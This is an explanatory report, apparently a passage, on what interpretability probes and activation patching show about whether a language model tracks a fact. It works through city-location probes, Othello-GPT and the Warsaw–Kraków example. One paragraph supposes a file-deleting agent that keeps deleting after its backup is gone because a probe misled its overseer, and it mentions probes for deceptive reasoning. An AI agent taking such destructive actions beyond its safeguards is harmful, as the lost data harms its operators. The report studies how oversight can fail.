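# Whether an internal feature that tracks an external fact shows that a model is engaged with that fact

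## What do probes and patches measure, and what would it mean for a model to be engaged with a fact?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability does this by studying the numbers a model computes between input and output, and what happens when researchers change them. Researchers have recently found patterns in these numbers that match facts outside the model. In a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, the patterns matched the positions of the pieces. In large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, they matched the location of a city named in the text.

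Findings like these match a pattern inside the model to a fact, such as where a city lies or which city is a country's capital. Whether they support the further conclusion that the model is engaged with that fact, and would respond if the fact changed, depends on what the methods measure and on what it would mean for a model to be engaged with anything.

### From text to activations

A language model is an artificial neural network made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how training sets these weights. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, over text that often runs to trillions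 of words, the network continues text well. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its responses to make it a usable chatbot. After this training, the weights of an ordinary deployed model stay fixed.

The input is what varies from one use to the next. The network converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. In a transformer, the design that dominates among language models, each layer adds its result to the vector it received. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the step as

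h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever that layer computes. One part of the layer, called attention, carries information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. Another part works on each position separately, and according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it often retrieves factual knowledge. From the final vector the model computes a probability for every token it could produce next.

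The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. They depend only on the weights and the input, so the same weights and the same text yield the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A fact about the world can therefore reach the activations by only two routes. It may have left traces in the training text, and through them in the weights, or it may affect the input while the model is running. A channel is a route into the input, such as a camera, a search tool, or a user who types in the news. A bare language model has only the text that someone gives it. Agents have more channels because they combine a model with what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, which is code that builds the prompts and calls outside tools.

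A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some property. Early researchers hoped to find single units that each responded to one thing. Many units turned out to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now look mostly for directions. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit, and the points for northern cities may lie further along some direction in that space than the points for southern ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and parts of circuits among the things that researchers call features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe a more troublesome ambiguity, which is that people use the word both for something inside the model and for the property outside it, such as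 a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal state the vehicle and what it represents the content. From here on, "feature" means the vehicle.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it. By that standard, a pattern that only predicts the concept is a candidate feature until someone has intervened on it.

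A probe is a second, much smaller model. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with grammar. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers that the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She runs the model on many sentences for which she knows the answer, records the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier to predict "singular" or "plural" from them. The language model's weights do not change. If the classifier does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry the information. In the simplest case the classifier is linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results. The probe's accuracy measures how well it can recover the property from the activations. The language model may never use that information, a limitation that van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap.

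Patching addresses that gap by changing activations and watching the output. In the textbook example of van Duijn and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and saves the activations. She then runs it on a sentence about the Colosseum, for which the correct answer is "Rome". Finally, she repeats the Colosseum run but overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that component carries information that the answer depends on.

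In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how language models answer a question about the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the network adds a particular vector to the activations. The output is "Warsaw" with this vector and "Poland" without it. The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, and got Beijing for China and Mogadishu for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often moved the right capital up the ranking of possible outputs without bringing it to the top. Still, the results are fair evidence that the vector helps the model get from a country to its capital.

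Researchers in these studies vary the sentence when training and testing a probe, and they vary the activations when patching. They don't change the external fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location. The experiments measure how internal states relate to inputs and labels, and how outputs depend on internal states.

### Encoding, use and present engagement

Reports of such experiments often conflate three claims. The first is that the model encodes the fact, meaning that someone could recover it from the activations. The second is that the model uses the encoding, meaning that its later processing depends on the feature. The third is that the model is presently engaged with the fact, which requires some dependence on the fact's current state. Probes provide evidence of encoding and patches provide evidence of use, but present engagement requires separate evidence.

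Philosophers already have names for something close to encoding and use. Millière and Buckner report that theories of representation have converged on two conditions. The information condition requires a state to carry information reliably about what it represents, and the use condition requires that information to guide the system's processing and behaviour. They add that a real representation must also be capable of being wrong, which these two conditions do not guarantee. A state can be wrong only if there is something it is supposed to track, and this is usually thought to be determined by the history of evolution or learning that shaped the state.

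Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, warn against confusing two senses of "representation". Engineers use the word for almost any useful internal encoding, which does no harm in engineering. It becomes a problem when people use the same word to support claims about what a model represents in the philosopher's sense, for which tracking a feature of the world is usually not enough. Saying that a model "is engaged with" a fact claims even more, because a state could meet every condition that philosophers set for representation and still have no connection to the present condition of the thing it represents.

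A thermometer outside a kitchen window illustrates the differences. The height of its column encodes the air temperature live, rising and falling with the weather. But nothing else in the thermometer depends on that height. When a person reads the thermometer and reaches for a coat, the temperature guides action in the system made up of the person and the thermometer, but not in the thermometer alone.

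A thermostat has encoding, use and live dependence all together. Its sensor responds to the temperature of the room, and the state of the sensor switches the boiler on and off.

A printed map has encoding and use, but no live dependence. It encodes the layout of a town, and a visitor uses it to choose her route (counting her as part of the system), but changes in the town don't change the map. If the council closes the footbridge tonight, the map will still show a way across tomorrow. The map may well be correct in every detail this afternoon, but only because of the original survey and because nothing has changed since.

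A language model without tools resembles the map in this respect, except that the map needs a reader to use its contents, while a model's later layers use the model's contents. A broken thermostat is a closer comparison. Suppose its sensor is stuck at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, below the setting of 70, so the boiler keeps running. An engineer who forces the reading up to 75 will see the boiler cut out and correctly conclude that the reading controls it. If the room happens to be at 60 degrees when she tests the thermostat, she will also find the reading accurate. But the room's temperature has no effect on the device, and both checks would give the same results on a working thermostat.

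### Four things that "engaged" can mean

The word "engaged" has no settled technical meaning, and people who apply it to an AI system may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean live dependence, in which the system's state depends on how the fact stands now, through an open channel. Had the fact been different, the state would have been different too. The thermometer has live dependence and the map lacks it.

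They may mean active use, in which the state currently governs what the system does. The jammed thermostat meets this standard, but a model does not if it could state a fact when asked and that fact plays no part in the task at hand. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a related distinction between occurrent states, which are active at a given time, and dispositional states, which are usually inactive but can become active. In a neural network, he places occurrent states in the activations and dispositional states in the weights.

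On a more demanding reading, a system is engaged with a fact only if it takes the content to be true. Chalmers stresses that a system can relate to the same content in different ways. It may believe that a war has broken out, have a war as its goal, or suppose that there is one in order to work out what would follow. A feature for "war" might be active in all of these cases, so finding it active does not show that the system believes there is a war.

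Finally, some people take engagement to mean perceiving the thing itself. Someone standing in a snowstorm has a relation to the snow that someone reading an accurate, up-to-the-minute forecast lacks. Some philosophers of perception hold that seeing an object involves the object directly, and that no report about it could replace this.

In this report, a system is presently engaged with a fact when its state depends on how the fact stands now, through an open channel (live dependence), and that state governs what the system does (active use). Other definitions would be defensible. This one combines two conditions because each is too weak alone: live dependence would count the thermometer as engaged, and active use would count the jammed thermostat. It requires nothing more because researchers can test both conditions without first deciding whether a machine has beliefs or perceives anything.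 The definition also fits the practical concern of whether the system's behaviour will change when the fact does.

The working sense of engagement is weak enough that a thermostat meets it. Chalmers says that a thermostat plausibly has representations, such as that the temperature is now 60 degrees, and goals, such as reaching 70, while allowing that it may have no attitudes of the ordinary kind. Philosophers who think that engagement requires a believer or a perceiver will say that the working sense leaves out what matters most, and they may be right about what the word means. But if a model fails even this weak test with respect to some fact, a probe result should not persuade anyone that it has passed a harder one.

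Being engaged with a fact is also different from being right about it. A thermostat that always reads three degrees too high is still engaged with the room's temperature, because its reading changes with the temperature and controls the boiler. A stopped clock shows the correct time twice a day but isn't engaged with the time, because its hands don't move.

"Now" has to allow for some delay, because a sensor takes time to warm up and a search engine may update its index overnight. A system that consults the index is engaged with the fact as it stood when the index was last updated, and a careful claim would include the delay. Retraining on newer text does not count as a very slow channel, because a channel, as defined above, reaches the input while the system is running. If retraining counted, a printed map would be engaged with its town through its future editions, and "engaged" would no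 longer mark the distinction it was meant to mark.

### Warsaw and Kraków

Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but a language model that hasn't been retrained goes on answering "Warsaw". He also supposes that for a short while the news is not widely known, so most people would still complete the sentence about Poland's capital with "Warsaw". Williams himself uses the example to show that the model's success depends on its task. "Warsaw" is now a mistake if the task is to identify the capital, but it is as good an answer as before if the task is to predict the word that people are most likely to write next.

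In the same example, suppose the model has no tools and gets the same plain question about the capital of Poland on the day before the move and the day after. On the day before, a probe trained on countries and their capitals outputs "Warsaw", which is correct. When a researcher patches the feature for the capital, the answer changes, so the model is using it. On the day after, the weights and the prompt are the same, so the activations are too. The probe outputs "Warsaw" again, and the patch has the same effect as before. If the researcher scores the probe against an up-to-date atlas, it will have one more error, but only because the atlas has changed. She could even relabel Poland, train the probe afresh and perhaps get "Kraków" from the old activations, but the new information would have come from her.

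The model's state did not depend on the capital's current location on either day, so the model did not lose contact with the fact when the capital moved. Before the move, the state was correct because the training text reflected earlier facts that had not yet changed. The move only revealed the lack of dependence. Inspecting the feature on the first day would not have revealed it, because the reading was accurate and the patch worked.

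A second copy of the model has a search tool that it consults before answering. Once the capital has moved and the search index has caught up, this copy receives different text, so its activations can differ and its answer may become "Kraków". It may well be engaged with the capital in the working sense, with a delay set by the index. But on the day before the move both copies answer "Warsaw", and a probe could give "Warsaw" for both. The copies differ in what each would do if the fact changed, and that depends on the channel as much as on anything in the activations.

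People can be out of date in the same way, as Williams notes. Someone in Gdańsk who has not heard the news will also say "Warsaw". But she can still receive new information, and a neighbour or a radio bulletin will probably correct her by the evening. The model without tools will give the old answer for as long as anyone runs it on those weights and that prompt.

The question matters in practice because people increasingly read model internals to decide how far to trust a system. Chalmers argues that safety work requires knowing an AI system's goals and its models of the world, and that mechanistic interpretability might reveal them. Barez and colleagues consider internal analysis most necessary for matters that outputs can hide, such as deceptive intentions. They also caution that when a probe signals deceptive reasoning, researchers still need targeted interventions to find out whether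 it is a false alarm. That caution is about whether the reading is correct. The Polish example raises a different worry, that someone can draw the wrong conclusion from a reading that is entirely correct about the model's state.

Suppose an engineer oversees an AI agent that deletes old files from a company's servers. A probe indicates that the agent's activations encode that a backup exists, and a patch confirms that the agent deletes files only when that feature is active. The backup does exist, so the engineer concludes that the agent is keeping track of it and lets the agent run overnight. Whether this is safe depends on what activates the feature, which she has not examined. If the agent checks the backup server before each deletion, losing the backup would stop the deletions. If the feature is active only because the agent's instructions mention a backup, the agent could keep deleting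 files after someone erased the backup, and the probe would still give the same reading.

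## What does it show that a fact can be read from a model's activations?

The engineer trusted her backup probe because its readings were accurate. A probe can be accurate for several reasons, some of which reveal very little about the model. Distinguishing these reasons requires looking at how researchers build probes and what they compare the results with.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to predict the latitude of cities. Let z be the vector of activations that a city's name produces at one layer, and y the city's latitude in an atlas. The probe's prediction is

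ŷ = Wz + b

where W holds the coefficients and b is a constant. She picks the W and b that make the squared differences between ŷ and y as small as possible over one set of cities, then tests the probe on others.

In a real model z has thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take these invented activations:

| City | z₁ | z₂ | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 3 | 0 | 60 |
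| Rome | 2 | 1.6 | 42 |
| Cairo | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Nairobi | −2 | 2.2 | −1 |

The best fit is ŷ = 10z₁ − 5z₂ + 30, which gives all four latitudes exactly. The test cities are Madrid (latitude 40) and Lima (−12). If Madrid's activations are (1.4, 1), the probe predicts 14 − 5 + 30 = 39. If Lima's are (−3, 2), it predicts −30 − 10 + 30 = −10. The squared errors add up to 1 + 4 = 5. If the probe had guessed the average of the two latitudes, 14, for both cities, they would have added up to 26² + 26² = 1,352. A standard score called R² compares the two sums, and here it is 1 − 5/1,352, or about 0.996. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average.

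The test cities matter because a probe can fit its training labels without finding a real pattern in the activations. With a third activation for each city, a linear probe could almost always match the four latitudes exactly, even if someone had shuffled them among the cities.

### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe's accuracy on new cases has several possible explanations. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, using the activations only to identify the current word. It may also rely on a surface cue, such as place names that begin with "San". Even if the activations do encode the fact, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses it.

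Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on the probe's own learning. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. A probe could do well by memorising that "walk" goes with "verb", as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, and pay no attention to the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "walk" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They then defined

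selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer, which can fit more complicated patterns, got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real tags very slightly favors the second probe, but it does nearly as well on the random ones. Shrinking its weight matrices from rank 1,000 to rank 10 barely reduced its accuracy and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

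Low selectivity is hard to interpret. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task looks nothing like language, since a word such as "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and that the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the measure was misleading. A method that other tests had found to be the most selective scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. Activations that clearly record which word is present can help with any task that depends on the word, even when the tags are random. Barez and colleagues therefore treat low selectivity as inconclusive.

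Researchers have since designed controls for the specific cue they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, so that position is the only cue left. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

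A control task replaces the real labels with meaningless ones. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, instead used labels from a different but equally orderly world. They trained a model with 350 million weights on short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each training text contained the program and the grids before and after it ran, but none of the grids in between. They then tested whether probes could recover features such as the robot's position and direction after each step of new programs.

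A capable probe might work out the robot's position by itself if the activations merely recorded the instructions. Jin and Rinard identify three paths by which the true rules of the grid can raise the probe's score: the text that trained the language model, the labels that trained the probe, and the labels that test it. Only the path through the language model's training text bears on what the model learned. To isolate it, they relabelled the data under altered rules, in which "turn right" turned the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward and "move" turned it right. They trained a second probe on these labels, using the same language model. If the probe were doing all the interpreting, it should have found both sets of rules equally easy. The "mediated" score is the difference:

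mediated score = accuracy under the true rules − accuracy under the altered rules

A positive difference provably implies some contribution from the language model if the altered rules are at least as easy to learn and to probe for as the true ones.

The mediated scores were positive for every type of probe, but they did not follow the same pattern as the raw scores. Some of the probed states came after as many steps as a complete training program, so the model had seen states at that depth as final grids. On these, the most complex probe had an accuracy of about 51%, and about 15 points of that remained after the subtraction. On states after fewer or more steps, its raw accuracy was higher, at about 58%, but only about 7 points remained.

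The method has limits. When Jin and Rinard altered the rules by swapping left and right, the difference fell to about zero. They attribute this to the labels being too similar, and hold that one positive result is enough and that a null result is not evidence either way. The method also requires a researcher to say what the text would have been under other rules, which is easy for a toy grid and hard for English. And a positive score concerns only what the model learned in training, not any information reaching it during a run.

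### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, carried out the city experiment on a large scale. Their main subjects were Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, which Meta had already trained. Gurnee and Tegmark trained only the probes. They ran each model on tens of thousands of names, saved the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes by ridge regression, which chooses W to minimise

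‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here each row of A holds the activations for one name, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets the penalty on large coefficients, which discourages memorisation. The table gives R² on test names for a layer 60% of the way through the model.

| Names | Property | Number of names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Coordinates | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
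| Places in the United States | Coordinates | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Coordinates | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones (0.926 instead of 0.911 for world places in the largest model). Putting a question about latitude and longitude before the place name also made almost no difference, so the information is present with or without the question.

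The test names were new to the probe, so it could not have succeeded by memorising a location for each name. But Gurnee and Tegmark worried that the model might encode only which country a place is in. A probe could then score well by learning each country's average latitude from the training labels, even if the model had no map. To check this, they trained probes with one whole country left out and tested them on places there. For each tested place, they measured the proportion of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and lower is better. For the largest model, leaving out a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from guessing.

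When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the predictions for it usually lay in the right direction from other places but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned some geometry and that the probe has memorised how to convert it into human coordinates. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of regional features might produce the same pattern.

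Surface cues are harder to exclude. About a quarter of the names in the world set included a state or province, and Gurnee and Tegmark changed "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activations at the state's name. But "Iowa" is still in the input, and attention can pass information from it to later tokens. Spelling probably does not explain everything, because larger models gave better results on the same names.

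The result is fair evidence of encoding. But the location it recovers is the one given in the model's training text, checked against a database that agrees with that text. Although different names have different locations, none appears with more than one, so the experiment does not include the kind of change that mattered in the Polish example. Text can encode location even for places that don't exist. Gurnee and Tegmark cite work by Louwerse and Benesh, who found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

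*Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same limit easier to see. It applies the design to the names of 117 landmarks in the human body, with coordinates from a standard atlas. A successful probe for "heart" would give the heart's position in the atlas, even for the few people whose hearts are on the right.

Soon after the study appeared, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *muddles about models* that correlations with space and time are not "causal, semantic models", though he had little doubt about the results. Gurnee and Tegmark claimed "literal world models" in the version he was answering, but in the revised abstract they claim only the "basic ingredients of a world model". They also altered individual neurons to test whether the model used them.

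### Worlds that exist only in the prompt

Some researchers probe for situations described in the prompt, such as which box holds a key, that can change from run to run. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) report conflicting findings in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*. Researchers had recovered the states of objects and their relations from a language model's activations as it processed a short text, but a similar, harder test gave negative results. Probes had also recovered the state of the board from a small model trained on Othello.

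Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to what each task requires. Suppose a text describes the objects in several boxes. A model must track where each object is to predict the result of moving the key to Box C, but it needs only the totals to report how many objects each box holds. A model tuned for counting could therefore count perfectly even if a probe failed to recover the key's location from its activations.

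One test of this used a planning task. The prompt lists some containers, their contents and a desired arrangement, and the model must produce the moves that achieve it. The probes tested for the full arrangement and for reduced descriptions that serve the goal, such as which object to pick up next and in which direction it lies. Models that did reasonably well, whether through task-specific training or better pre-training, tended to preserve the reduced descriptions and lose the full arrangement. Pre-trained models that performed close to chance preserved neither well. The test required the two kinds of description to differ. In Othello they are nearly the same, because the legal moves reveal most of the board, so successful probing there does not show whether a model maintains a board for any purpose beyond choosing moves.

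A failed probe for the full state is therefore poor evidence that a model is not tracking what matters for its task, and a probe that succeeds on one task may fail on others. These experiments improve on the geography study in one respect, because the researchers vary the state and can see whether the activations follow it. But they move the key by editing a sentence, so the activations follow the description, and would follow it just as well if it were a wrong description of a real room.

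### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists debated this question before AI researchers did. They train classifiers on brain scans to predict what a person is looking at, usually using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. They often infer that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the "decoder's dictum" in *Decoding the Brain*.

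They reconstruct the argument for the dictum before attacking it. If a pattern of activity represents something, later parts of the brain must be able to decode it. On many accounts, a later neuron does so by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. So whatever a linear classifier can decode, the brain should be able to decode too.

Ritchie and colleagues object that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy". A classifier will use any weighted sum that separates the conditions, even if the brain uses a different one or none at all. In one experiment, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, a region that specialises in motion. Failure to decode information also doesn't show that it is absent. In macaques, recordings from single neurons show that certain regions strongly represent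 the identity of faces, yet decoding from MRI fails there. Ritchie and colleagues argue that even a match between decoding and behaviour is not enough, because the brain may be using correlated information from another region. They want a psychologically plausible model that connects the structure of the activity to behaviour. In work they cite, people responded faster when the pattern of activity lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

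The objection only partly applies to language models. A typical voxel in the visual cortex contains about 40,000 neurons, so accidents of blood flow and anatomy can make a property decodable. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can record every activation directly. The assumption about weighted sums is also much safer for a transformer, because its layers are designed to apply them to the vectors they receive. But the later layers have their own coefficients, so they may not use the combination that the probe found.

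In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a signal passes from a transmitter to a receiver. De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that decoding studies treat the experimenter as the receiver, when the question is whether the rest of the brain can receive the signal. They imagine a thermostat whose heater switches on or off with each pulse of current. Someone who measures the current cannot tell what it means without knowing how the heater responds. They also describe a patient with a large gap in his visual field whose visual cortex still shows a normal map of that field. The patient apparently cannot use this map, even though an experimenter can read it.

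De-Wit and colleagues grant that the experimenter is sometimes the right receiver, for example when doctors look for signs of consciousness in a coma patient. A safety monitor that reads a probe and raises an alarm is also a right receiver. It can use information that the model does not use, as long as the probe remains accurate in the conditions where it runs.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) separates several claims that the word "represents" conflates. In its notation, s is the property of interest, r is the neural response and n stands for other properties. H(s) is the uncertainty about s, and I(s;r) is how much knowing r reduces that uncertainty. A vertical bar means "given".

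| A response is | when | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| sensitive to s | it carries information about s | I(s;r) / H(s) |
| specific to s | s accounts for most of its variation | I(s;r) / H(r) |
| invariant to n | n makes no difference to it once s is fixed | 1 − I(n;r∣s) / H(r∣s) |
| functional | later processing uses its information about s | Interventions on r |

A probe's accuracy measures how sensitive the activations are to a fact. The full activation vector for "Madrid" is sensitive to latitude but hardly specific to it, since it also encodes the country, the language and much else.

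Pohl and colleagues use apples to illustrate the main problem. Suppose half the apples in an experiment are red and ripe, and the other half are neither. A response to colour will then have a perfect sensitivity of 1 to ripeness. In a variety where colour and ripeness are unrelated, the same response will have a sensitivity of 0. Gurnee and Tegmark faced a version of this problem because a response to country could look like a response to latitude, so they left out whole countries to separate the two.

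### The best case for decoding

Decoding is most defensible as evidence for a weaker claim than the dictum, namely that the activations are sensitive to the property. Pohl and colleagues point out that a probe's performance on new data gives a lower bound on this sensitivity. Suppose a property is present in half the cases, so that there is one bit of uncertainty per case. If a probe's average loss on new cases is 0.3 bits, the sensitivity is at least about 0.7 bits, allowing for sampling error. A better probe might reveal more, but no probe can create information that is absent from the activations, so a complicated probe is as legitimate here as a linear one. Restricting the probe makes sense when it is also supposed to imitate how the system reads its own states.

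Researchers can then use controls to narrow down where the information comes from, and a mediated score to trace some of it to the language model's training. They also learn from the result which activations to alter to test whether the model uses the information. Ritchie and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that decoding is valuable when other evidence supports it.

The lower bound applies only to the kind of variation in the test, however, and Pohl and colleagues supply the measure that matters for present engagement. Conditional sensitivity is the information that r carries about s once n is known:

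I(s;r∣n) / H(s∣n)

Let s be the current capital of Poland and n the exact text of the prompt. A model without tools produces the same activations r whenever n is the same, so I(s;r∣n) is zero, however accurate the probe. If the capital changes while the prompt stays the same, H(s∣n) is above zero, so conditional sensitivity, I(s;r∣n)/H(s∣n), is 0. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, each name has only one location, so H(s∣n) is zero too. The ratio is then 0/0, which is undefined, so we cannot use these data to measure this kind of sensitivity.

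## What does it add that changing the feature changes the output?

Even a perfect probe leaves open whether the model uses the information that it recovers. Researchers test that by changing the activations.

### A patch, step by step

In the Eiffel Tower example, the clean prompt could be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the contrasting prompt could be "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the contrasting prompt with the clean run's activations swapped in at one place, such as layer 12 at the last token of the landmark's name.

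She now measures how much of the difference between the first two runs the swap has restored. Researchers often use logits, which are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Let D be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The normalised effect is

effect = (D_patched − D_contrast) / (D_clean − D_contrast)

Suppose D is 6 on the clean run, −4 on the contrasting run and 3.5 on the patched run. The effect is (3.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.75, so the swap restored three quarters of the difference. An effect of 0 means the swap did nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. The effect can be above 1 if the swap overshoots, or below 0 if it pushes the answer the wrong way.

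The score depends on the choice of contrast. Both prompts ask for a city, so a component that carries only the information that the answer is a city has the same activations in both runs, and patching it scores zero even if the model could not answer without it. The scores for different places also don't have to add up to 1. If two components each carry the answer and either is enough, patching either one into the Colosseum run gives a score close to 1. But patching the Colosseum activations for one of them into the Eiffel Tower run changes little, because the other still supplies "Paris". Researchers who try only one direction can therefore overrate or underrate a component.

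Patching replaces activations with those from another run. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, or holds a feature at a chosen value, to push the output in some direction. Erasure removes the information about a property so that neither a probe nor the later layers can recover it.

These interventions do not all give the same kind of evidence. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is a lever that the system "actively exploits". The experiment shows that the feature can control the output, but it is weaker evidence about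 what the feature does in an ordinary conversation, because the model never produces such a high value by itself. Switching the feature off while the model answers a question about the bridge would be a better test of that.

### Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the current state of the board has to be worked out from the list of moves.

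Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F5 or D6. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned only to predict the next move. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games could not explain this accuracy. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a model on the rest, that model's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

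They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes always got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained copy of the network.

That comparison makes it less likely that the probe computed the board entirely by itself, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the probe might still be computing the board from a record of the moves, or that the model might encode the board in a form that the rest of the model doesn't use.

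Li and colleagues tested this by changing the board that the activations encoded. They took an unfinished game, picked one square, and chose a new state for it, for example black instead of white. They then adjusted the activations x at the latest move in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the step size. The procedure is the same as training a probe, except that the probe stays fixed and the model's activations change.

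A single edit did not last. In one example, the disc returned to its old colour at the next layer because attention brought in unedited information from earlier moves. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each later layer, and the new colour remained.

They scored the result by comparing the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most likely moves. Each illegal move on the model's list counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from it. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board before the edit and 0.12 after it. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 errors per board is about six wrong moves per hundred boards.

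Another 1,000 cases used altered boards that no legal game could reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because such boards could not have appeared in the model's training data. The later layers must be computing legal moves from the encoded board, at least in large part, and not just reproducing moves that tend to follow a familiar sequence.

### Mine and yours

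The failure of the linear probes turned out to be a matter of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained model and relabelled the discs. They used "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. These are the best accuracies they report for any layer:

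| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

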